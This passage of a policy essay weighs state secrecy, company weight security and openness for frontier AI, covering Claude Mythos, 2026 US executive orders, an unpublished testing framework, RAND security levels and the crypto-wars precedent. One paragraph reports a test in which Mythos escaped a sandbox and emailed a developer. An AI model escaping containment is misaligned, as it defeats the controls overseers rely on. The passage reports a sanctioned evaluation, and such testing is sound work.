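Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, disputes the first step of the argument, Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI is imminent, which he says rests on assumptions that need much more scrutiny. If AGI is decades away, a government that imposes secrecy on today's laboratories accepts all the drawbacks for very little benefit. This objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because governments have since become alarmed by models, whether or not those models count as AGI.

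*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the second step. It argues that most military technology depends on a whole industrial base rather than on one hard secret. Its author's start-up built effective "scaffolding", the software that helps a model plan and act, with a few engineers in a few months, so that know-how can hardly stay secret for long. Chips and giant computing clusters are much harder to reproduce. The argument is persuasive about scaffolding, but Aschenbrenner was mostly worried about training methods, which may be harder to rediscover. It is also less persuasive about stolen weights, because a thief gets the trained model without having to build a cluster.

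Few people deny that rivals will try to steal the most capable models. Aschenbrenner thought China had not yet begun to try its hardest, and he took some comfort from that.

The disagreement over the fourth step is limited to attacks that a major state treats as its top priority. Aschenbrenner grants that companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage, and he cites trading firms that keep their secrets even though those secrets would lose their value after an hour's conversation with a competitor. People who would guard only the weights think companies could resist much stronger attacks with government help.

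*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) accepts the danger but casts doubt on the fifth step. It treats China as having already penetrated the laboratories and says other powers probably have too. But a national project would have to use existing parts, and the report warns that the Chinese government could have hidden surveillance or sabotage devices in some of them. Factories in Taiwan make most AI chips. Moving production to the United States would take years, and until then a government could classify everything in a laboratory and still be spied on through its hardware.

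Most of the prominent calls in 2026 for a stronger state role stop short of secrecy. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher want the government to take responsibility for laboratory security. According to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wants the government to have the power to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find too dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. A government could do both without classifying any model weights.

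### The evidence from Claude Mythos

The best support so far for the first step of the argument came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, calls this a first for the industry. She also describes a test in which Anthropic asked the model to try to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The model escaped and then emailed one of its developers to tell him.

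Anthropic instead shared the model with selected organisations through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. R&D World reports that Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs with it, 400 of them serious. Across about 50 partners, the model flagged more than 10,000 previously unknown serious flaws. Mozilla's figure is the most convincing because an outside organisation examined the flaws closely enough to fix them. Flaws that a model has only flagged may be hard to exploit, or may not be flaws at all.

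For a while, a private company, Anthropic, was deciding which parts of the US government could use its Mythos model. In late April, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that more than 40 organisations had the model but that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the country's main civilian cyber defence agency, did not. Anthropic had briefed the agency and may have had good reasons for its choices, but anyone who regards Mythos as a weapon will find it odd that a company decided who could use it.

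The test in which Mythos found weaknesses in sensitive government systems within hours was also part of Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) stresses that this was a "red-team" exercise, in which the owner of a system invites an attack to learn from it.

Senator Warner's stronger claim, that Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems, is second-hand. He named General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, as his source. Finley reports that the NSA declined to comment when the Associated Press asked. Until someone who took part confirms Warner's version, the unnamed official's milder one is safer to use.

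The milder version still supports the claim by advocates of state secrecy that a model can be a weapon. But it weakens their claim that the state can keep one safe, because a classified model would sit on the kind of network in which Mythos found the flaws. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. The Congressional Research Service also raises the concern that, under the June order, sensitive details about many companies' models would accumulate in federal systems, making those systems a more attractive target.

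In a letter asking the government to lift its June export order against Anthropic, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them regularly used other models, including open ones, for the same work. They had a professional interest in getting their tools back, but if they are right, restricting access to Mythos alone would keep little from an adversary.

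### The June order and memorandum

Trump called off an earlier plan to sign an order, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, cut the government's early access to a new model from 90 days to at most 30, according to R&D World.

The White House order directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to create the classified benchmark and set its threshold. The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA when deciding which models are covered. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own result.

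The order also calls for a voluntary framework. A developer may ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, give the government early access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it next, possibly before the public does. Early access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access will leak or steal the model. As the order is worded, these requirements apply only to the government's access. They would protect a company's model from careless or dishonest officials, but they do not require the company to protect it from spies inside the company.

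The clause ruling out mandatory licensing conceded little. According to a commentary in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing by order without some basis in statute.

The order therefore accepts that a model's cyber skill can be a matter of national security, but it doesn't make the model a secret. The Congressional Research Service compares this approach to how the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, treats dual-use goods such as lasers and sensors. That is a better comparison than the atomic bomb, since companies routinely sell lasers and sensors to civilians.

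The White House memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, goes further on security. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to help willing companies protect their most advanced technology, including through research that "the private sector cannot undertake alone". With that phrase, the White House concedes part of Aschenbrenner's fourth step. The help may include better physical and cyber security for data centres, and the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive. The memorandum also gave agencies 90 days to plan advanced AI computing facilities with high security requirements.

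Another provision gives the government a reason to hold its own copies of models. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off, weaken or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. This is easier to ensure when the model is on the government's own machines than when it is on the supplier's. But under the public text, the companies keep ownership and the security partnerships are voluntary. The classified annex, due by early September, may go further.

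### What became of the framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Unlike the benchmark and the threshold, the framework is not classified. When reporters asked about publication, a White House official said its unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

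Much of what outsiders know comes from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August. They told Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that during the 30-day review a model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. This is the measure in the order and the framework closest to what Aschenbrenner proposed, but it lasts a month at most. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. By then the weights and the methods behind them have existed for some time, so a spy could have stolen either before the special protection began.

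The framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It expressly excludes open models once they are released. This is realistic, since nobody can recall a published file, but it means an equally capable model would be exempt from the security rules if its developer published the weights.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting accepted the arrangement. They could not scan or photograph the document, so some are working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source summarised the document's definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The document had no procedure for reporting accidents to the public. Officials were handling an unclassified document about as cautiously as a classified one, and critics object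 that outsiders cannot check how officials use it.

Companies have taken part anyway. Even before the framework existed, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and officials cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its next major model, Astra, and called the process "productive". Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place, CBS News notes.

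The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner wrote about it, and the White House does not appear to have published it since. Public announcements now concern a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as one page of voluntary promises about safety controls and audits. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to set up minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027.

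## The case for guarding the weights and leaving the science open

Under both the framework and the accord, companies keep the weights of the models they make. A second camp thinks companies should keep the weights but guard them far better. Researchers would still publish and change jobs without a government clearance, and most products would stay on sale. Only the trained weights of dangerous models would get the protection that a state gives its weapons data.

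The camp's main text is *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study in which RAND set out its five security levels. The study does not argue for leaving the science open. RAND left source code, architecture and training data out of its scope but called protecting them crucial, and it took no position on which models need high security. The case for leaving the science open comes partly from RAND's reasons for starting with the weights and partly from objections security specialists have since made to government-style secrecy.

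### Why the weights come first

A thief who has the weights can use the model almost immediately, while one who steals anything else has more work to do. The weights are also easier to confine than know-how. A later RAND study points out that a company can keep its weights in one place, but not insights that sit in code, documents and people's heads.

The weights get harder to confine as more customers want their own copy. In October 2023 OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary, unreleased models outside the company and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Less than two years later, the weights of its o3 model were at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The laboratory probably guards them better than most offices would, but it is still one more place to defend. RAND warns that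 a single less secure copy can undo thorough protection elsewhere.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND interviewed 32 people, including six government specialists in information security, eight senior security staff at frontier companies and two experts on insider threats. It used the interviews and the published literature to compile 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary, such as guessing a password, bribing an employee or exploiting an unpatched software flaw. Others are methods of spy agencies, such as reading a computer's stray emissions. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover.

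Most entries had a real example. Intruders got into LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, by first exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. Another example is a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and capabilities, with each class able to do everything the classes below it can. Experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each class was to succeed in a single operation using each vector, assuming the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. The published scores are a rough "center of mass" of the experts' opinions rather than measurements.

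Eight attack vectors scored 1, the lowest mark, for the three weaker classes of attacker but higher for state attackers. A company can be very good at stopping criminals and still have no defence against these eight, because it has never needed one.

The experts agreed much less about what states can do than about what ordinary hackers can do. Many of the national security specialists said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that a count of known attacks would understate the danger. That is reasonable, but the same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the scores that matter most.

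### Whom each level should stop

The five security levels correspond to the five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, a commercial cloud provider's guarded data centre |
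| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
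| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

The definition of the highest level, SL5, is more tentative than the others. A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

The difference between SL4 and SL5 depends more on how much priority the attacker gives the operation than on which country is attacking. The leading states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but they give only a handful top priority. The same intelligence agency could therefore be an SL4 attacker one year and an SL5 attacker the next, if its government decides that a rival's model is its most important target. Aschenbrenner expects China to make that decision, so a company at SL4 would have no good answer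 to his argument.

SL5 requires protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret compartmented intelligence. At that level, the security wanted by those who would guard the weights and leave the science open looks much like what advocates of state secrecy want. The two positions still differ on who runs the security, how much it covers and whether a leaker has broken a secrecy law.

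In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Some of its experts thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, however, argues that proven technology is enough to build a very secure site for running finished models, provided that users accept fixed software and limited connections. Such a site would suit an intelligence agency much better than a company running a chatbot for millions of customers.

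### What to do first

Few companies need to begin with SL5. RAND (2024) lists eight urgent priorities for frontier companies and thinks a company could complete most of them within about a year.

- Write a security plan aimed at theft of the weights.
- Move all copies to a small number of monitored systems.
- Cut the number of people with access.
- Harden the software through which people use the model, so that nobody can pull the weights out through it.
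- Set up a programme to detect insider threats.
- Build several layers of defence, in case one fails.
- Hire outsiders to attack the system as a real enemy would.
- Adopt confidential computing, in which hardware protects the weights even while the chips are using them.

The third item caused the most argument. Some experts said that the weights could not be secure unless access fell to the low tens of people, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose that a foreign service has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of recruiting any given person with access, and that each attempt is independent of the others. Its chance of recruiting at least one person is then

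1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63% with 1,000 people

1 − 0.999^30 ≈ 3% with 30 people

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and a real intelligence service would choose its targets. But the calculation also shows why the fourth item can partly replace the third. If 970 of the 1,000 people can use the model only through software that blocks access to the file, a spy gains much less by recruiting one of them.

Defences against the most capable states take longer to develop. They might take five years, to use RAND's example. They include physical limits on the flow of data out of the system, special hardware to hold the weights, and isolated networks for training and research. RAND therefore advised companies to start soon.

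### The SL5 Task Force

A group of security specialists took up that advice in March 2025 by founding the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort across the industry. Lisa Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, who runs the policy institute IST. It had about 40 members when she described it in a talk that May. By the following March, its technical track alone had 100 members from frontier laboratories, government and data-centre companies.

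The Task Force wants companies to be ready, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to adopt it now. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as suitable buildings and chips. The standard is meant to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's existing spying infrastructure.

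A model that serves paying customers cannot be air-gapped, so the Task Force plans mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. At that point, the model would earn more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers, so the company could afford to keep its best model off the internet and sell weaker ones. It is uncertain whether a company would give up the revenue. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) still listed as an open question whether anybody could run a model for users at SL5.

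The draft borrows heavily from the rules for secret government buildings but puts the company in charge. The company's chief security officer approves the building, and the company's own vetting replaces a government clearance. The company also decides which of its models need this protection, so a company that finds SL5 too expensive could avoid it by deciding that its model is not dangerous enough.

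Thiergart gave several reasons for not handing the job to the government. She said its clearance process is too slow for the industry, and that dividing information into sealed compartments, as secret programmes do, would reduce productivity too much. Many of the best technical staff are not American citizens, she said, and laboratories cannot replace them. She added that frontier engineers do not want to move to the desert to be near a data centre. Thiergart is describing her own industry and wants its cooperation, but her point about foreign staff is hard to dismiss, because the export order of June 2026 shut Anthropic's foreign employees out of models their own company had made.

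### What the companies have promised

Anthropic has tied its published plans to the RAND scale, and it has also loosened them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original 2023 policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model developed a certain dangerous capability, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this meant pausing if the company could not have those measures ready in time.

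The third version, from February 2026, changed this. Anthropic now argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the revision in force in July, lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do. It separately lists measures the company thinks the whole industry should take, but the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

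Anthropic recommends that the industry apply roughly SL4 security to any model that could replace one of the few world-class specialists needed to design a new biological weapon. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the mention of SL4 and the recommendation that security should hold even against a company's chief executive. These recommendations are better than none, but Anthropic has not promised to follow them.

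Anthropic has made a firmer commitment that applies if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that can automate AI research. It would then delay development as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The commitment does not apply in a close race, when theft would matter a great deal.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out its more practical security goals. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, and postponed a research project on them from May to September so staff could work on ordinary hardening. On 19 October, it reported that it had built a prototype of its main research systems under "extreme security practices" and measured how much they slowed work down, though it had not concentrated on matching physical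 security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future" and had begun adding some of the necessary controls to its working systems.

That is a noticeable change in five months, though a prototype is still far from a guarded data centre. The October update also added goals for the physical security of data centres, which matter more now that Anthropic is building its own. By 1 July 2027, the company aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. It redacted parts of the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders will have to rely largely on its own account of whether it has succeeded.

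OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former chief information security officer of Google DeepMind both helped with the SL5 draft, as did several people from Anthropic. Thiergart and colleagues state that being thanked in the draft does not imply endorsement of all of it. Nor does it commit OpenAI or Google DeepMind to reaching SL5. In 2023 OpenAI promised to keep investing in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards, but it did not name a security level that outsiders could hold it to.

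### What anybody has checked

Public estimates of the companies' actual levels are rough, and they go out of date quickly.

- In September 2024, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company was meeting SL3. He gave no evidence for individual companies.
- In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4, while some were much further behind. She called this her own estimate, because companies do not publish their levels.
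- In 2026, the press account of OpenAI and Anthropic put both at or below SL3.

The estimates are consistent with slow improvement, but none is a published audit. Auditors also have no official certificate to audit against, since RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that claims to be "at SL3" may mean that it has most of the listed measures, or that it believes it could stop a criminal gang.

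Under Anthropic's policy, a third party reviews about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were good. A fuller review of the company's risk reports is required only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and be free to publish their criticisms. These rules are good, but they take effect late. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord could be useful sooner if they look at theft as well as how the models behave.

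Ordinary mistakes are easier for outsiders to see. In spring 2026 a draft announcement of Claude Mythos leaked because Anthropic's publishing system made files public by default and somebody had not changed the setting, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. No weights leaked, and it would be unfair to judge the security of the weights by that of a publishing system. But RAND's list of ways to lose the weights includes the same kind of error, a wrong setting that nobody notices.

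### What a company cannot do alone

Speed is the best argument for leaving the job to companies. The NNSA's head has complained about how long the government takes to buy a computer system, while several of the urgent measures need only a company's decision and a year's work. But a company can also change its mind quickly, and a law, though slower to pass, would be harder to drop. Anthropic delayed its isolated-network project by four and a half months with a note on a web page, and it removed its promise to pause when it revised its policy.

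Vetting is a more serious weakness. A company can interview referees and monitor what its staff do on its computers, but it cannot see intelligence files that might link an applicant to a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance, and concede that it may not be enough against the attackers they have in mind. They suggest that companies may also need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Belfield had already suggested that companies might need help from intelligence agencies to reach SL4 and SL5.

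A company can try to deter theft by making it more expensive, but it can't prosecute a spy, expel a diplomat or threaten a foreign government. The added expense may not discourage a state much. RAND points out that a new way into a web browser might cost $500,000 to develop, but an agency that already has one can use it again for far less. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts what mattered most. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first, and technical protections for the weights came fourth and eighth.

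Several of the priorities paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI laboratories, and the paper recommends more of both. They disclose this, and it matters little for the top recommendation, deterrence, which only a government can carry out. A bigger concern is that the three documents share contributors. Vijay Bolina, the former Google DeepMind security chief, advised on RAND's 2024 study, helped with the SL5 draft and co-wrote the priorities paper. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both the 2024 study and the priorities paper. Their view that companies need government help is informed, but because of this overlap, the documents' agreement on it does not amount to three independent findings.

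Gekker and colleagues want the government to share secret intelligence about threats with laboratories, adapt its vetting to them and pay for security that no company could justify commercially. The government could do all of this without classifying any models, and the White House memorandum of June 2026 already offers some of this help to companies that want it. The need for such help therefore weakens the claim that companies can protect the weights alone much more than the claim that the science can stay open.

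The SL5 draft gives more reason to doubt the second claim. Besides the weights, its list of things to protect includes AI research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model. Thiergart notes that such a secret may be only a couple of lines of code, which makes it much harder to guard than a file of a terabyte or more. A company that followed the draft would have to keep some of its research secret, though under its own rules rather than the government's.

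## The case against secrecy

People oppose corporate and government secrecy for different reasons. Many scientists believe they find errors sooner and make faster progress when research is open. Advocates of open weights want anyone to be able to download and run a powerful model, both for its everyday benefits and to defend against attackers. Advocates of public oversight mostly accept that governments need some secrets, but think nobody can trust or correct a safety test that outsiders cannot examine. Answering one of these arguments often does not answer the others.

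### Open research

The graphite story that Aschenbrenner tells in favour of secrecy also supports the case against it. Walther Bothe had no published figure to check his graphite measurement against. A laboratory that stops exchanging results with outsiders puts itself in the same position, and its errors, which at an AI company could include mistakes in safety tests, may go unnoticed for years.

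In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, studied how the Soviet Union was getting American technology. It found that a good deal had leaked, by many routes, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

President Reagan's administration cited this finding in National Security Decision Directive 189, dated 21 September 1985. The directive made it policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" (White House, 1985). If national security required control over the results of federally funded research, the government was to classify them. Officials who thought a result too dangerous to publish therefore could not just pressure the scientist to keep quiet.

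The directive covers less than its admirers sometimes suggest. It defines fundamental research as work that scientists ordinarily publish and share, and excludes proprietary research and product development. Most work at frontier AI companies is proprietary and privately funded, so the directive does not require OpenAI to publish anything. It also allows restrictions that Congress has put into law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, welcomed the policy but warned of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum.

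Officials also began to depart from the rule. After the attacks of September 2001, complaints grew about limits on publishing unclassified military-funded research. In June 2008 John Young, the under secretary of defence responsible for research, told the armed services and defence agencies to stop imposing these limits, according to *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington. Ashton Carter, who later held the same post, issued nearly identical guidance, and the federation could not tell what had prompted it.

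### The dispute over cryptography

The NSA's quarrel with academic cryptographers in the late 1970s is the closest precedent for a government trying to restrict a field that businesses also need. Until then, governments had held most of the knowledge of how to make and break codes. Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages needed the same key, and somebody had to deliver it safely beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way around this problem, now called public-key cryptography. The recipient publishes one key, which anybody can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key private to unlock it.

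The NSA feared that public knowledge of cryptography would severely hamper its intelligence work, according to a history of the dispute from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Hellman and his fellow researchers thought that a society increasingly dependent on computers would also need to protect private information. American law classed cryptography as a weapon and banned its export without a licence. SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA* describes how Hellman has since told audiences about his fight with the agency in July 1977, when prison looked like a real possibility. His group still presented its work at a Cornell symposium that October.

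The NSA then asked Congress for a law limiting the publication of cryptography research. According to The Encryption Compendium, an online guide to the subject, neither Congress nor the Carter administration was willing, so the agency set up a voluntary system in which researchers could send it their papers before publication.

The NSA also approached the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of the research. In July and August 1980 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, wrote to the NSF about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reports that the NSA expected open publication of the probable results to seriously harm national security. The agency suggested that both men contact it directly about funding. If they had taken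 its money, it would have had much more say over what they published.

The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes years of conflict over publication clauses in research contracts, contact with foreign visitors, and NSA review of talks for open meetings. Officials had applied export rules to scientific meetings held inside the United States, because a foreigner in the audience might take the information home. The order that cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from its models in June 2026 rested on similar reasoning.

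Academic cryptography flourished despite all this, and public-key methods now protect bank payments and much of the web's traffic. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had discovered the main ideas several years before the Americans published them, but GCHQ kept them secret, so businesses could not use them. Inman later thought he should have worried less. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes his remark in Stanford's alumni magazine that he would have been interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

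The precedent is good evidence for leaving methods open. The voluntary review did not stop the field from growing, and a law might have deprived the United States of years of work on security that its companies needed. The precedent is much weaker evidence for publishing the weights of AI models. Encryption mainly protects people, while a model that finds software flaws can help an intruder as easily as a defender. Mathematicians elsewhere can also rediscover an idea with little equipment, but reproducing a frontier model's weights takes chips, data and a great deal of money.

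### Open weights

Supporters of open weights think these differences matter less than the benefits of wide access. A hospital with its own copy of a model can adapt it to local records without sending patients' details to a supplier. It can also keep using the model whatever happens to the supplier, unlike Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Hickok expects few foreign businesses to rely heavily on models that can be shut off overnight, and thinks American secrecy will push allied countries towards other suppliers.

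Defenders of computer systems also benefit from wide access. Mozilla could use Mythos to repair Firefox only because Anthropic had chosen it as a partner. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program might never be chosen, but could download an open model.

Companies that publish weights also have commercial reasons to favour openness. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, makes the chips that many people use to run them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and two cabinet secretaries in the week before officials presented companies with an AI framework that exempted open models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Officials told the companies that they might later end the exemption. There is no public evidence that the meetings influenced it.

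Some open developers are unhappy with the exemption as well. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that they worry customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. The exemption also covers releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are among those that worry Washington most. Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit that is suing to obtain the framework, submitted an article by Mark MacCarthy to a court. MacCarthy argues that the review should apply to open-weight models too.

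The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them. After the Fable 5 bypass, Anthropic could put a stricter filter in front of every user. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but people who already have the old one can keep using it and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Defenders may also gain less than attackers, because finding a flaw doesn't repair it and people may be slow to install a fix, as in the LastPass break-in.

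The case for publishing a model's weights is strong when other models can already do the same harm, because keeping one more model private prevents very little, but it is weak for the first model with a dangerous new skill. A developer could delay publishing such a model until defenders have used it to repair important software, but it would have to guess how long the repairs will take and could not recall the weights if it published too early.

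### Objections to the unpublished framework

Advocates of public oversight focus mainly on the rules for testing models. Critics of the White House's unpublished framework include people who otherwise disagree about regulation.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, called it disappointing that the White House had blocked release of a framework that "shapes access to the most advanced AI models". She wants a civilian agency to oversee AI, so that people can see and question what it does. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, asked "what could go wrong?" about the government's secret early access. According to Nolan, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules than Thierer does, said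 of the framework that if "only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work".

Hickok compares the arrangement with drug and car testing, where regulators publish at least some of their criteria, and courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine the records. The June order, by contrast, requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. A small company or a university researcher can't find out how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently.

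A Semafor columnist makes the same comparison with drugs and cars but thinks critics exaggerate how much the government is hiding. He argues that the science of testing AI is so young that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He also thinks the real purpose of early access is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would reasonably keep private. That may explain why officials want secrecy, but it also weakens any claim that their review makes a model safe for the public.

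The government may be publishing less about its other tests too. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent two White House officials a letter about reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If the reports are right, outsiders have lost civilian results they could have compared with whatever the NSA finds.

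### What the requests for records produced

Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. According to the Daily Signal, he argued that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the agencies carrying out the framework do not have executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice confidential. He called final decisions of this kind "textbook public records". No result of his request appears to be public.

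Protect Democracy made a similar request for the framework on 7 August and got a clearer answer. Ten days later, the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had few resources for the search, according to Protect Democracy's court filing (2026). The organisation sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it said that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress.

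By mid-September the White House science office had handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found nearly all the useful content blacked out (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). He quotes Deana El-Mallawany, the organisation's lead counsel, who called secret regulation "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

The government then withheld everything else it had found, despite an agreement that The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the two sides had struck in September. Its letter of 30 October covers 30 records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes in detail:

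- The "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, is seven pages long.
- A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, is also seven pages long. The government offered it as the record of the framework's legal authority, although Trump did not sign the final order until nine days later.
- The other 28 records run to 46 pages. They are emails, and one letter from the Commerce Department, that tell AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before release.

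The government gave several reasons for withholding the framework, including a national security exemption that applies only to properly classified information. Yet in August a White House official had called the framework unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, which American rules allow even after someone has requested a document, or they may be claiming an exemption that does not apply. The wording of the government's letter does not show which, because it warns of "grave damage", which matches neither the standard for Secret nor the one for Top Secret.

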